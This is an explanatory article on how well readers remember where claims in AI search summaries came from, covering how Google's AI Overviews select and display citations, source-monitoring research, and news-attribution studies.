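# Whether users remember where AI-summarized claims came from

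## What is an AI summary, and what counts as its source?

An AI summary is a text that a language model writes in answer to a search or a question, usually with links to web pages. The best-known kind is Google's AI Overviews, which were introduced in 2024 and appear above the list of links on many results pages. They passed 2.5 billion users a month in June 2026, according to company figures in EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. The Chinese search engine Baidu also produces summaries, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity give the same kind of answer without a results page.

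For most of the web's history, search engines returned a ranked list of pages, and people generally had to open one to get an answer. With an AI summary, they can read the answer without opening a page, so they may learn a claim without seeing the website that published it. Psychologists have long known that people can remember a claim and forget who made it, and philosophers have long argued over when it is reasonable to believe what others tell us. AI summaries make both issues part of everyday searching.

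### From a search to a summary

When someone types "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", an example from Google's guide for website owners, Google's software first determines whether to show a summary. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives two conditions: the summary should add something to the ordinary results, and Google should have high confidence in its quality. The company aims to keep summaries off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and may leave them off breaking news. Users cannot turn the feature off, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, but they can hide the summary after each search with a "Web" filter.

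An AI summary in Google starts with an ordinary search. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the company's November 2026 account of the next steps. The software checks that the top-ranked results fit the query and passes snippets of them to the model. It may also run several related searches at once, which Google calls "query fan-out"; for the weedy lawn, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". A customized version of Gemini, Google's language model, then writes a single text from the results. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, the model draws on pages the software has just fetched as well as on its training.

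The model adds links last, citing pages that support the text, a step Google calls "corroboration". By that description, a linked page supports a sentence. It will often also be the page the model got the sentence from, but it may not be.

Nor do the cited pages closely match the list underneath. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 summaries in March and April 2026 and found that 29.8% of the cited domains were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same search. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, compared individual pages instead of whole domains and found a wider gap: of all the pages in either list, on average only 18% were in both. So a reader who scrolls down from the summary to the ordinary results is mostly looking at different pages. (The cited pages do not always support the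 text either; Xu and colleagues found no proper support for 11% of claims.)

An answer box, an older format that Google calls a featured snippet, is a passage copied from one web page and shown above the search results with a link to that page. The technology site 9to5Google describes it as "quote-based". A reader who wants to know who wrote the passage can visit that page. A sentence in an AI summary may have no such page, because the model composed it, perhaps from parts of several articles, and a search for its exact wording may find nothing. Ouyang and Narechania (2026) write in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* that ordinary links delegate trust "to the original websites". A conversational system instead composes the answer itself and selects references to support it. The answer box falls between the two, since Google selects the passage but the website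 is responsible for its wording.

### How often summaries appear, and how they show their links

On December 7 and 8, 2025, Grossman and colleagues ran 5,000 real user queries on a simulated phone in Newark, New Jersey, and got an AI Overview for 51.5% of them. This is the newest figure for a representative set of searches.

Rates vary widely around that average. In the same study, 17.4% of shopping keywords taken from Amazon produced a summary, compared with 94.6% of requests for an explanation taken from Reddit. Phrasing also affects the rate. A set of full questions produced summaries 86.2% of the time, and the same questions cut down to keywords did so 76.5% of the time. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, about half of them on sports, and got a summary for 13.7% of 55,393 queries. The share was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 84.3% for those starting with "how". *The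 Rise of AI Search* (2026) sampled real queries across 243 countries and found that in 2025 AI answered 58% of health queries, 65% of general-knowledge queries and 13% of shopping queries.

How often political searches return an AI summary can depend heavily on which queries a study uses. Grossman and colleagues got a summary for 93.8% of their political queries, while Xu and colleagues got one for 7.5% of theirs. The most likely explanation is that trending political searches are mostly about the day's news, for which Google says it limits summaries, but neither study tested this.

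The December 2025 figure is probably too low by now. *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026), by the search-tracking firm DemandSphere, reports that the share of brand-name searches with a summary rose from about 27% for most of the month to 90.5% on September 27 and stayed above 80% afterward. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), researchers ran about 500 queries on each engine in Chinese and again in English. Google returned a summary for about 97% of queries in both languages, while Baidu returned one for 82% of the Chinese queries and 4% of the English ones. Neither set of queries is representative of everyday searching, so the results are better evidence of the direction of change than of its size.

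A typical AI Overview has eight or nine links. Google shows them as small icons in the text, grouped cards with site names and article titles, and swipeable carousels. In May 2026 Google began placing more links directly beside the words they support. On a desktop computer, hovering over one of these links shows a preview with the site's name or the page's title (Budaraju, 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*). Hovering over a group of links opens a pop-up (9to5Google, *Google is making source links a bit more clickable in AI Overviews*). Phones have no cursor, so a phone user may see an icon where a desktop user can see a name. Google also hides part of a long summary, including any links in it, until the reader presses "Show more".

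The layout of Google's AI summaries changes often. In October 2026 Google promised more inline links, placed higher up, and thumbnails on the links at the end, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites*. But the analytics firm Peec AI found that the share of summaries with their first inline link in the top third of the text fell from 76.8% on September 21 to 51.8% on November 20, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Pushing Links In AI Overviews Further Down The AI-Generated Answer*. Both can be true, since a summary can gain links while its first one moves down. Google also removed the citation cards beside the text from desktop pages in October, and by mid-November it was showing three by default, more legibly than before, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews With Unfaded Citation Cards*. The same month, it was testing source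 icons at the bottom of the summary instead of the top, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Placing Citation/Source Icons At Bottom Of AI Overviews*.

A study that used one month's page layout may describe a page that users no longer see. This matters because what readers can remember about a source depends first on what the page displayed.

Chat assistants also vary in how they display references. Ouyang and Narechania examined nine of them in July 2025. All nine put references in the text, six also used a sidebar, and five used a footer. Five marked references with numbers, which don't identify the source on their own.

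### Four things a reader might call the source

Suppose someone searches for "does green tea help bleeding gums" and finds this sentence in the AI summary: "Rinsing with cooled green tea twice a day can reduce gum bleeding by about a third." The claim and its sources are invented for this example. A link icon after the sentence leads to an article, "Seven home remedies for sore gums", on a pharmacy chain's website. The staff writer took the figure from a trial by a periodontist, Ana Ramalho, who had sixty dental students rinse with tea for four weeks.

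A reader asked where the claim came from could truthfully name Google, the article, the pharmacy chain or Ramalho's trial. These are four layers of source: the search company or AI system that composed the sentence, the cited page, the publisher of that page, and the person or study the page relied on. A reader can credit Google without knowing that a language model wrote the sentence, and Xu and colleagues suspect that many do.

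Each layer helps answer a different question about the claim. The trial bears most directly on whether the claim is true, though sixty dental students over four weeks is thin evidence for the general public. Knowing the publisher helps a reader consider motive, since a pharmacy chain may also sell mouthwash. The article lets a reader check the wording, because the staff writer may have written "in one small trial" and the model may have left it out. Google's name gives only a rough idea of how often its summaries get such claims right.

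Some layers are also easier for the reader to see than others. Google's name is on the page. The chain's name and the article's title appear if the layout has a card for them or the reader hovers over the icon. Ramalho's trial appears only if the model mentioned it or the reader opens the article. Some readers who seem to have forgotten a source therefore never learned its name.

When our reader mentions green tea to a friend a month later, she might correctly remember one layer of the source and forget the others. She might say "Google says it helps", which is accurate but doesn't narrow down the source much, because she could say the same of everything else she looked up that month. She might recall the pharmacy chain from its logo on the card, but not which article it was. Or she might remember that there was a dental study, perhaps because the summary contained the word "trial", but forget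 the chain, the article and the periodontist.

If she remembers the article's title, she can find the publisher at once and probably the trial. If she remembers only the chain's name, she has a whole website to look through. If she remembers only that she used Google, she can repeat the search, but Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews vary more between two runs of the same query than ordinary results do, so the article may not be there the second time.

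Real citations are often less clear than this one. Xu and colleagues found that the four most common hosts in AI Overviews were YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook and Instagram, which together made up about 17% of the links. If the gum advice had come from a dentist's video, "YouTube" would name the platform but not the dentist responsible for the advice. Google has begun to add a creator's name or handle, or a community's name, to some of these links.

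The distinction also matters for memory experiments. Asking participants whether a claim came from an AI or a person tests the first layer, while asking which website it came from tests the third. People might do well on one test and badly on the other without the results contradicting each other.

### Three outcomes that can come apart

AI summaries might change what people remember, what they believe and what they do, and each calls for its own measurement.

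Source memory means remembering where, or from whom, one got a claim. It differs from item memory, which is remembering that one has encountered the claim before. Researchers test source memory by showing people claims and later asking where each came from. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in claims matches how often the claims are right, so measuring it requires knowing both how confident people are and which claims are right. Opening the original means visiting a cited page, which browser logs can record. Google advises users to click the links and check important information in more than one place, but *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a study of US adults, found clicks on cited sources in only about 1% of visits to AI Overviews.

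The three may sometimes rise and fall together, but they can also change separately. A reader who opens the pharmacy's article sees the pharmacy's name and page layout for longer, which could well help her remember the source. But she could also read the article and forget within the week whose it was. And if Google printed publishers' names in larger type, more people might remember the pharmacy chain without any more of them visiting its site.

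Trust is even less closely tied to remembering sources. Someone who has forgotten every source can be well calibrated if she trusts summaries about as much as they deserve. Remembering the source will not help her if she wrongly considers pharmacy chains authorities on gum disease. Opening the article could even make her calibration worse, because if the staff writer misread the trial, she would find the error repeated there and become more confident in it. Her calibration can also change if summaries become more accurate while her trust stays the same, improving or worsening depending on where it started.

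Trust that matches accuracy on average can also hide a failure to tell correct claims from incorrect ones. If 90 of 100 claims are right and a reader is 90% confident in every one, her overall level of trust is exactly correct, but she doesn't know which ten to doubt. Trusting correct claims more than incorrect ones is a separate ability, called discrimination, and she would need it to know that the sentence about green tea was worth checking.

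## How does memory keep track of where a claim came from?

A month after her search, the woman with the green tea tip may feel that she simply remembers reading it on a pharmacy's website. Most psychologists who study source memory think she infers this from clues, usually without noticing. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out the standard version of this view, the source-monitoring framework. Source monitoring means the mental processes by which people attribute a memory to an origin, such as deciding which website or friend it came from, or whether it was a dream or a real event.

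### Memories come without labels

According to the framework, a memory contains features of the event but does not normally include a label stating where it came from. Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring*, mention people, places, colors, emotions and the person's thoughts at the time. When some of these features come back to mind later, the person judges what sort of event would have left them. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that it was on the radio, not television. Mitchell and MacPherson (2017), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory*, give the example of trying to recall which of two friends, Chris or Alex, told a joke. If Chris has the deeper voice, remembering a deep voice suggests that Chris told it.

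People also infer a claim's source from what they think each source tends to say. Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2021), in *Source memory for advertisements*, describe someone who decides that a statement came from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics, though they may remember nothing about the newspaper. Such inferences work well when a source publishes what people expect, but go wrong otherwise. If a pharmacy chain published an article against mouthwash, readers might later attribute it to a dentists' association.

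Most of these judgments are quick. Johnson and Mitchell expect people to take more care when a mistake would have serious consequences, for instance by searching for details that might contradict their first impression. In their example, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that week. A person passing on a tip about green tea has little reason to check so carefully.

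Correct and incorrect attributions come from the same process, so a wrong one can feel just as convincing. People can even credit a source with something they inferred themselves. In a 1973 experiment that Johnson and Mitchell describe, people heard that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor, and many later remembered hearing that he broke it. Similarly, if the article on gums reported less bleeding, a reader might remember reading a promise to prevent gum disease.

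Sometimes people recall too few features to connect a thought with any particular event. Johnson and Mitchell note that people may then attribute the thought to general knowledge or belief. *Who Said What?*, a study of memory for witnesses' accounts, similarly notes that people can know something without remembering the event where they learned it. Our reader might therefore feel that green tea is good for gums without considering where the claim came from.

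One recent study complicates the claim that memories carry no labels. In *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory* (2026), participants tried to recall whether an object's surroundings had struck them as expected or surprising when they first saw it. They often recognized an object but forgot that its setting had been expected. The researchers suggest that people may attach a tag such as "surprising" to an event, and may later recall the tag without the scene. If so, memory holds something like labels, but a tag for surprise would not identify a website, so a reader would still have to infer which one she had been reading.

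### Why people lose the source before the claim

Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024) explain in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring* that people can recognize an item, such as a claim, from a partial memory record but need a more complete one to identify its source. Mitchell and MacPherson stress that the features of an event must also be bound together in memory, since a single feature rarely identifies an episode. A reader could remember both the claim about green tea and seeing a pharmacy's logo that day without knowing that the two belonged together.

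Similar sources are hard to tell apart because the features they share don't help distinguish them. Johnson and Mitchell report more errors when events from different sources are more alike in meaning or appearance. The size of this effect depends partly on how researchers score source memory. Murnane and Bayen (1998), in *Measuring memory for source*, questioned some analyses in one study of similarity because its measure of source memory relied on an important assumption.

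Attention at the time of reading also affects memory for sources. According to Huang and Shanks (2021), in *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, poor attention during learning harms source memory more than it harms recognition. People can lose a source within seconds if they had no need to attend to it. *Rapid source forgetting across modalities* describes an experiment in which participants repeatedly judged whether a color word, printed in black, matched a patch of color shown just before or after it. They found this easy, but when unexpectedly asked which color the patch had been, they were as likely to pick the color the word had named as the patch's actual color. They remembered both colors but not which was the word and which was the patch. Similarly, someone who wants to stop her gums bleeding needs the advice but can use it without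 noticing who gave it.

Delay also weakens memory for sources, since the features of an event and the links between them can both fade. Sleep during the delay also has an effect. In *Does sleep benefit source memory?*, researchers tested people after 12 hours. Those who had slept scored 0.61 on a common measure of source memory and those who had stayed awake scored 0.57, but the two groups did not differ reliably in recognition. Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues (1994) raised the possibility that aging disrupts memory for sources more than other kinds of memory.

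### How psychologists test source memory

Tanyas and Kuhlmann (2023) ran a typical experiment in *The temporal development of memory processes in source monitoring*. Sixty young adults studied 72 German nouns, each shown for four seconds at the top or bottom of a screen. The position served as the source, and the researchers told participants to learn it. After three minutes of arithmetic, participants saw the nouns again, mixed with 36 new ones. They judged whether each word was old or new and, for words they called old, whether it had appeared at the top or the bottom. Half of them answered the position questions in a separate block at the end. On average, participants recognized and correctly placed 41% of the studied words, compared with the 25% expected from random clicking.

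At test, the words appeared in the center of the screen, with no hint of their original position. This standard practice may underestimate what people have stored. Symeonidou and Kuhlmann (2021), in *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory*, devised a test that shows the source again to make stored information about it easier to retrieve. On the web, a reader who cannot name the pharmacy unprompted might still recognize its page.

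Source memory is usually scored as the share of items correctly recognized as old that a person also credits to the right source. Cooper, Greve and Henson (2017), in *Assumptions behind scoring source versus item memory*, point out that this score still depends on how well people recognize items and how they guess. The standard remedy is a multinomial processing tree model, which goes back to Batchelder and Riefer (1990), in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*. This statistical model splits the answers on a memory test into true memory and guessing. Each branch of the tree is one possible route to an answer and has its own probability.

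### A worked example

Suppose a reader sees many health claims, half on a pharmacy's website and half on a newspaper's. Later she takes a test that mixes these claims with new ones. She recognizes an old claim with probability 0.8 (all numbers here are invented). When she recognizes one, she remembers its source with probability 0.2. When she doesn't recognize a claim, she guesses that it is old with probability 0.45. Whenever she calls a claim old without remembering its source, she guesses either website with equal probability.

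The table follows 1,000 claims from the pharmacy through the tree. The right-hand column is for a second reader, who is identical except that she never remembers a source.

| Route through the tree | Source memory 0.2 | Source memory 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the claim and remembers the source | 160 right | 0 |
| Recognizes the claim and guesses the source | 320 right, 320 wrong | 400 right, 400 wrong |
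| Doesn't recognize it, guesses "old", guesses the source | 45 right, 45 wrong | 45 right, 45 wrong |
| Doesn't recognize it, answers "new" | 110 | 110 |
| Right answers among claims called old | 525 of 890 (59%) | 445 of 890 (50%) |

These scores overstate how many sources a reader remembers because they include correct guesses. The first reader scored 59%, but she remembers the source of one recognized claim in five and guesses the rest. The second reader remembers none of the sources and gets half of them right by guessing.

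With even guessing between two sources, the whole calculation reduces to one formula. Let r be the probability of recognizing a claim, s the probability of remembering its source once she has recognized it, and b the probability of guessing "old". Then:

share correct = ½ + ½ × rs / (r + (1 − r)b)

The score therefore depends on recognition as well as source memory. If the first reader's recognition fell from 0.8 to 0.4 and nothing else changed, her score would drop from 59% to 56%. A researcher might report that her source memory had declined, though she would be as good as before at identifying the sources of the claims she recognized.

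Guessing one source more often than the other distorts the score much more. Suppose the second reader, who remembers no sources, guesses the pharmacy 80% of the time because the claims are about health. She will be right about 80% of the pharmacy's claims and 20% of the newspaper's. A study that tested only the pharmacy's claims would wrongly suggest that she remembers sources well.

New claims let researchers separate memory from guessing. Researchers commonly simplify by assuming that people detect new claims as often as they recognize old ones, here with probability 0.8. The reader then calls 9% of new claims old, because she guesses "old" for 45% of the 20% she is unsure about. She calls 89% of old claims old, and subtracting the 9% gives her recognition rate of 80%. New claims never had a source, so how she divides the ones she calls old between the two websites shows how she guesses.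 Researchers count the accuracy that guessing doesn't explain as source memory.

These estimates also rest on an assumption about the order in which memories are retrieved. Cooper and colleagues compared the tree used above, in which a person first recognizes an item and may then retrieve its source, with a tree that reverses the order. In the second tree, a person may recall the item and its source together, and if that fails may still find the item familiar. With the numbers above, the first reader has a 0.16 chance of recalling both and, failing that, a 0.76 chance of finding the claim familiar. Suppose illness destroys her ability to recall both together but leaves familiarity intact. Only one number changes on the second tree, but on the first her source memory falls to zero and her recognition slips from 0.80 to 0.76, so a researcher using the first tree would report two impairments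 instead of one. In data from young adults, older adults and people with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, Cooper and colleagues found that the choice of scoring method changed the conclusions. They add that "there is no theory-neutral way of scoring data".

So to interpret a report that some percentage of people remembered their sources, readers need to know how many sources those people had to choose from and whether the researchers corrected for guessing. The scores of 0.57 and 0.61 in the sleep study are not corrected for guessing, though the study also used a multinomial model.

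### Why people remember who holds an opinion

Source memory can depend on the claim itself, as well as on the reader and the sources. Mirny and Spiller (2025), in *Source Memory Is More Accurate for Opinions than for Facts*, ran 13 experiments with 7,510 participants, preregistering their plans publicly before collecting the data. Participants saw a series of people, each with a name, a computer-generated photograph and several claims, some facts and some opinions. After answering a few questions about themselves, they saw some of the claims again and chose who had made each one from a list of faces, half of which were new.

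In the first experiment, people matched 46.8% of opinions, such as "Chocolate ice cream tastes better than zucchini", to the right person, but only 34.3% of facts, such as "Aristotle was a Greek philosopher". That gap was 12.5 percentage points, compared with about 3 to 5 points in later experiments with Airbnb reviews, book reviews and claims about an invented disease. People recognized facts and opinions about equally well overall, so the difference seems to be in how well they remembered the source.

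Even these scores include some correct guesses. In one experiment with book reviews by six reviewers, participants matched 36.6% of opinions and 32.8% of facts to the right reviewer. If those who had forgotten picked one of the six at random, participants actually remembered the source of about 24% of opinions and 19% of facts.

Mirny and Spiller propose that an opinion is more strongly linked in memory to the person who holds it because it tells us something about them, whereas a statement about Aristotle could have come from anyone. In one experiment, they added facts about the speaker, such as "I play tennis every Monday". People attributed 42.2% of these correctly, about as many as opinions (41.1%) and more than facts about the world (38.2%). In another, they told half the participants that the people shown were only passing on randomly assigned book reviews written by others. The advantage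 for opinions was 1.0 point in this group, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 3.3 points among the other participants, but the evidence for a difference between the groups was weak (p = 0.092).

The basic finding is better supported than that, though it has limits. Ten of the 13 experiments found an advantage for opinions, though two of those ten tested it by asking people to draw conclusions about a speaker or choose someone to ask for advice. The other three found no difference. In one of these, participants read long film reviews and identified the source only about a fifth of the time, for facts and opinions alike. In another, the sources were invented media outlets, and people identified the source of 26.8% of opinion headlines and 27.7% of news headlines. That experiment is the closest of the 13 to reading websites, so the advantage for opinions may not extend to publishers.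 Mirny and Spiller suggest that readers may need to know an outlet already, or see a named journalist, before an opinion reveals much about the source. When they reran their analyses to allow for the chance that they had picked unusual claims, the evidence became weaker. For the Airbnb reviews, for example, the t-value fell from 2.35 to 1.29, below the level of about 2 usually needed for statistical significance.

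In the experiment with the hat, people were worse at identifying who had presented a review when they thought that person was only passing it on. Their accuracy fell from 36.8% to 27.5% for opinions and from 33.5% to 26.5% for facts.

### Reading ease

AI summaries are usually easy to read, which may help or harm memory for sources. Psychologists call this ease of processing "fluency". Fluency can make a word or claim feel familiar, and many theories of memory treat familiarity as separate from recollection, in which people remember details of the original event. If source memory depended entirely on recollection, fluency should not affect it.

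Huang and Shanks found a connection between how fluently people read a word and whether they remember its source. In their first experiment, 48 students studied words in large or small type, placed high or low on a screen. In the test, each word slowly emerged from behind a mask, and students pressed a button as soon as they could read it. The time they took measured fluency. They then said how well they remembered the word and where and in what size it had appeared. Across the experiments, participants identified words faster when they went on to get the source right than when they got it wrong.

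This is a correlation, and the most likely reason is that people who learned a word well both read it and remember its source more easily. Fluency can also make people more likely to choose a particular source. Huang and Shanks describe experiments in which a word flashed just before the test word, too briefly to notice, made the test word easier to process. Participants then tended to say they had studied the test word in the typeface they were looking at, whether or not they had.

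Fluency in these studies means how quickly people recognize a single word at test, whereas the smoothness of a summary affects readers when they first see a claim. These results are therefore not evidence that well-written text helps people remember its sources. There is also an older argument that familiarity cannot help someone choose between two equally familiar sources. If the green tea claim feels familiar to a reader, but all the websites she might have got it from feel about equally familiar, she can tell only that she has seen the claim before.

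### What the theory predicts for AI summaries

None of these experiments used an AI summary, so what follows is a prediction based on the framework and the layout of the summaries. Only experiments with AI answers can test it.

Suppose a reader opens three pages about bleeding gums. A pharmacy's article has a green banner and mouthwash advertisements, a blog has the dentist's photograph and a few bad jokes, and a health service's page is a plain numbered list. These features could later help her remember which page a claim came from. If she reads an AI summary of the same pages instead, the claims appear without those features, in one style and typeface, on a Google page that looks much like any other. The site names may still appear on cards or link icons, where she may or may not look at them.

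The framework therefore predicts that people will remember the pages a summary cites less well than pages they have read themselves, and that people who never look at the links will remember almost nothing about those pages. In the processing tree, source memory for the cited pages should fall toward zero, while recognition of the claims should stay about the same. A raw score could hide much of that fall, as it does in the worked example.

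People with no memory of a page will still have a view about where a claim came from if someone asks them. They should then fall back on plausibility and credit medical advice to a hospital or a health service. Mirny and Spiller found a pattern of this kind in their medical experiment, where people wrongly credited experts with laypeople's facts more often than with laypeople's opinions. Facebook and Instagram are among the sites that AI Overviews cite most often, so some advice from a stranger's post may end up in memory as a doctor's. (Whether people also come to believe it more is a separate question.)

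Whether readers will remember that a claim came from the summary itself is harder to predict. The summary has a distinctive place on the page and a recognizable style, which should help a reader remember that she got the claim from Google's summary and not from a friend or a newspaper. But chat assistants write in much the same style, so she could still confuse Google's answer with one of theirs. The hat experiment also suggests that readers who think of Google as merely passing on what websites say may form a weaker link between the claim and Google.

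Wording should also affect whether readers remember a source. Summaries mostly state facts impersonally, which on Mirny and Spiller's account gives readers little to attach to a source. Reporting that Ana Ramalho, a periodontist, rinses with green tea herself should make her easier to remember than the statistic alone would. The result with invented media outlets gives reason to doubt that the same would hold for the pharmacy chain.

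Some features of summaries could instead help readers remember sources. A link beside a sentence might help a reader connect the claim to its source. Someone reading one short text may also have attention to spare for the links, whereas someone with four tabs open may lose track of which tab a claim came from.

The framework predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. A summary can only take away source memory that people would otherwise have had. If most people skimmed web pages and forgot the site's name within a day, losing details such as banners and jokes would barely reduce their source memory.

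## How well did people remember their sources before AI summaries?

Among British news readers who reached a story through a search engine in 2017, 37% could name the outlet within two days. This is the best measurement of how well people remembered their sources when they still clicked through to web pages.

### News readers in Britain

Kalogeropoulos and Newman (2017), in *'I Saw the News on Facebook'*, compared people's memory of where they had read news stories with records of their browsing. The participants belonged to a panel run by the polling company YouGov and had agreed to let it track their desktop and laptop computers. For four weeks in March and April 2017, when someone spent at least five seconds on a story from one of about 20 popular news sites, YouGov could send them a survey about it, which they answered 10 to 48 hours after reading. The survey gave the headline, and the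 95% who remembered the story said how they had come across it and picked the outlet from a list. In all, 1,609 people completed 3,128 surveys, about a thousand for each route to a story.

| Route to the story | Named the right outlet | Named it when it was their main news source | Named it after reading only the headline or a few lines | Remembered the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, from another page on the same site | 81% | 92% | 75% | 76% |
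| Search engine | 37% | 72% | 22% | 57% |
| Social media | 47% | 80% | 30% | 67% |

People who came through search or social media remembered the route better than the publisher.

Kalogeropoulos, Fletcher and Nielsen, in *News brand attribution in distributed environments*, analyzed the same tracking data and found that direct visitors were still far more likely to name the right outlet after allowing for demographics and media habits. Nielsen (2018), in *Do people know where they get their news from?*, reported that how often people named the right outlet also varied with how much of the article they read, how interested they were in news, and whether the outlet was their main one.

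Readers who went directly to an outlet were more often loyal to it. The outlet was the reader's main news source in 62% of the surveys about direct visits, compared with 13% of those about search. Loyalty explains only part of the difference in memory between routes, although Kalogeropoulos and Newman conclude that it explains almost all of it. Loyal readers who came through search were still 20 percentage points less likely to name the outlet than loyal readers who went directly. The published numbers also imply that about 32% of search readers who weren't loyal named the outlet. If 62% of search readers had been loyal, and loyal and other readers had remembered at the same rates as before, about 57% would have been right overall. The mix of readers therefore accounts for roughly 20 of the 44 points between search and direct visits, or less than half of the gap.

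Some of the correct answers were probably inferences. Someone who gets most of her news from the Guardian can pick it from a list without remembering the page, which is consistent with the source-monitoring framework. The survey had no invented headlines, which would have let the researchers estimate guessing. Most people who got the outlet wrong chose "can't remember", which suggests that wild guessing was rare, but the next most common wrong answer was the BBC, Britain's best-known news site. The true share who remembered the outlet may therefore be somewhat below 37%.

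Recall also varied by outlet. Among stories reached through social media, readers correctly credited 69% of the Guardian's and 68% of BuzzFeed's, but only 29% of the Sun's and 27% of the Mirror's. Kalogeropoulos and Newman attribute this partly to familiarity and partly to a distinctive look and tone. BuzzFeed had its own colors, icons and emojis, and the Guardian printed its logo on the pictures it posted. The tabloids covered much the same stories as their rivals in a similar voice.

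Memory for the source also varied with the kind of article. Readers who came through search or social media named the outlet for 59% of opinion pieces, 42% of news articles and 27% of explainers, which answer a question or give background to an issue. This order matches Mirny and Spiller's finding that people remember who holds an opinion better than who states a fact, and here the sources were real publishers. But the opinion figure rests on only 92 surveys, and Kalogeropoulos and Newman suspect that opinion pieces did well because they tended to be about politics, which readers remember better anyway.

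Of the stories in the study, explainers are the most similar to what AI summaries now replace, since Google shows a summary most often when people ask for an explanation. Readers who reached an explainer through a search engine named the outlet in 24% of 182 surveys. Kalogeropoulos and Newman attribute this to the similarity of the search results. When they searched for an explanation of Article 50, the clause under which Britain left the European Union, they found almost identical headlines from different newspapers.

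The study has limits that matter for the comparison with AI summaries. It covered only news sites visited on computers. It also counted only people who clicked, so it left out those who read a headline and snippet on the results page and moved on. Google helped fund it, though the result is hardly flattering to search engines.

### Links in the United States

American data from a year earlier are weaker but point the same way. For *How Americans Encounter, Recall and Act Upon Digital News* (2017), Pew Research Center surveyed about 2,000 online news consumers twice a day for a week in early 2016. It asked anyone who had followed a link to a story in the previous two hours to write down the outlet. On average, people gave a name 56% of the time. They did so 78% of the time when the link came from a news organization's email or alert, 52% when it came from social media, and 50% when it came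 from a friend or relative.

Pew had no browsing records, so it could not check the names people gave. Some were clearly wrong, since 10% of those who followed links wrote "Facebook" at least once even though the question told them not to name a social network. Pew also asked after only two hours, while the British study waited a day or two. Pew's unchecked 52% is therefore not much better than the checked 47% in Britain.

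The two studies found opposite age patterns. In Pew's data, people under 30 named a source 47% of the time, compared with 61% for people 50 and over. In Britain, 18- to 24-year-olds who reached a story through social media were almost twice as likely as those 55 and over to name the right outlet. Pew counted any source named, while the British researchers counted only correct ones. That might explain part of the difference, but the studies also differed in country and in how long after reading people were asked.

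In Pew's survey, people could name a source for 76% of links to business stories and 71% of links to political ones, but for only 50% of links to health news. Our reader with the bleeding gums was looking up health information, whose source people often forget.

### Source blindness

One likely cause of poor memory for outlets on social media is "source blindness". Otis, in *social media prominence study*, describes this as the tendency of people scrolling down a feed to miss the differences between its sources, for example between a BBC report and a blog post.

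George Pearson, a communication researcher at Ohio State University, tested whether people pay less attention to sources when a feed mixes different kinds of content. Some people saw news and entertainment posts mixed together, and others saw the same kinds of posts sorted into categories. Those with the mixed feed tended to pay less attention to sources, according to Ohio State News' *How social media makes it difficult to identify real news*. Pearson also points out that Facebook shows a New York Times article and a stranger's blog in the same colors and typeface.

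Pearson's result concerns attention while reading, which comes before memory. Pearson and Cappella came closer to measuring memory in *Scrolling Past Public Health Campaigns*. They built a mock feed of posts on six topics, sorted for some people and unsorted for others, and tested what people recalled about a new tobacco product. The unsorted feed lowered recall on some measures but not all. They measured recall of the information, not its source, so even this is only indirect evidence about whether people remember sources.

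### Remembering where instead of what

In 2011 the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments in the journal Science that are now the best known on memory and the internet. They concluded that people who expect to have access to information later recall less of it and more about where to get it. Journalists and researchers came to call this the "Google effect".

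In the first experiment, students answered easy or hard trivia questions, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. They then named the color of words on a screen as fast as they could while remembering a six-digit number. People tend to be slower at this when the word itself catches their attention. After hard questions, the students were especially slow with words such as "Google". Sparrow and her colleagues took this as a sign that not knowing an answer makes people think of the internet.

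In the other three experiments, people typed trivia statements into a computer. In the second, people who believed the computer would erase what they typed recalled more than those who believed it would save it. In the third, people were also better at recognizing erased statements than saved ones. In the fourth, the computer saved each statement in one of six folders with generic names such as "Facts". People later recalled about half of the folders and less than a quarter of the statements.

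The fourth experiment comes closest to testing source memory, but its design made the folders easier to recall than the statements. The researchers mentioned a statement's subject when they asked for its folder, and there were only six folders to remember. They gave no such help with the statements. The folder name also only identified where the computer had saved a fact, not who stated it or whether they could be trusted. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, noted that the study didn't involve the internet and that people might have behaved the same way with notebooks or friends.

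Later researchers could not reproduce the first experiment. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues published replications of 21 social science experiments from Science and Nature, and the color-naming effect did not appear among their 104 original participants or after they added 130 more. Sparrow objected that they had shown words repeatedly, had given people only one number to remember per block of words, and had used outdated terms. (Her own list had included Altavista and Lycos, two early search engines.)

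Hesselmann (2020), *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, fixed three problems in earlier work. German participants saw each word once, memorized a new number before every word, and read up-to-date terms, such as "WLAN", that other people had rated as strongly related to the internet. After hard questions, the 89 people in the main analysis took 821 milliseconds to name the color of a computer word and 825 for other words. The data were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. Hesselmann also found that the key result in the original paper came from only four words, and that the original team had given conflicting accounts of whether 46 or 69 students took part. Another replication, Shaw (2022), gives its result in its title, *No evidence for priming computer terms and question difficulty*.

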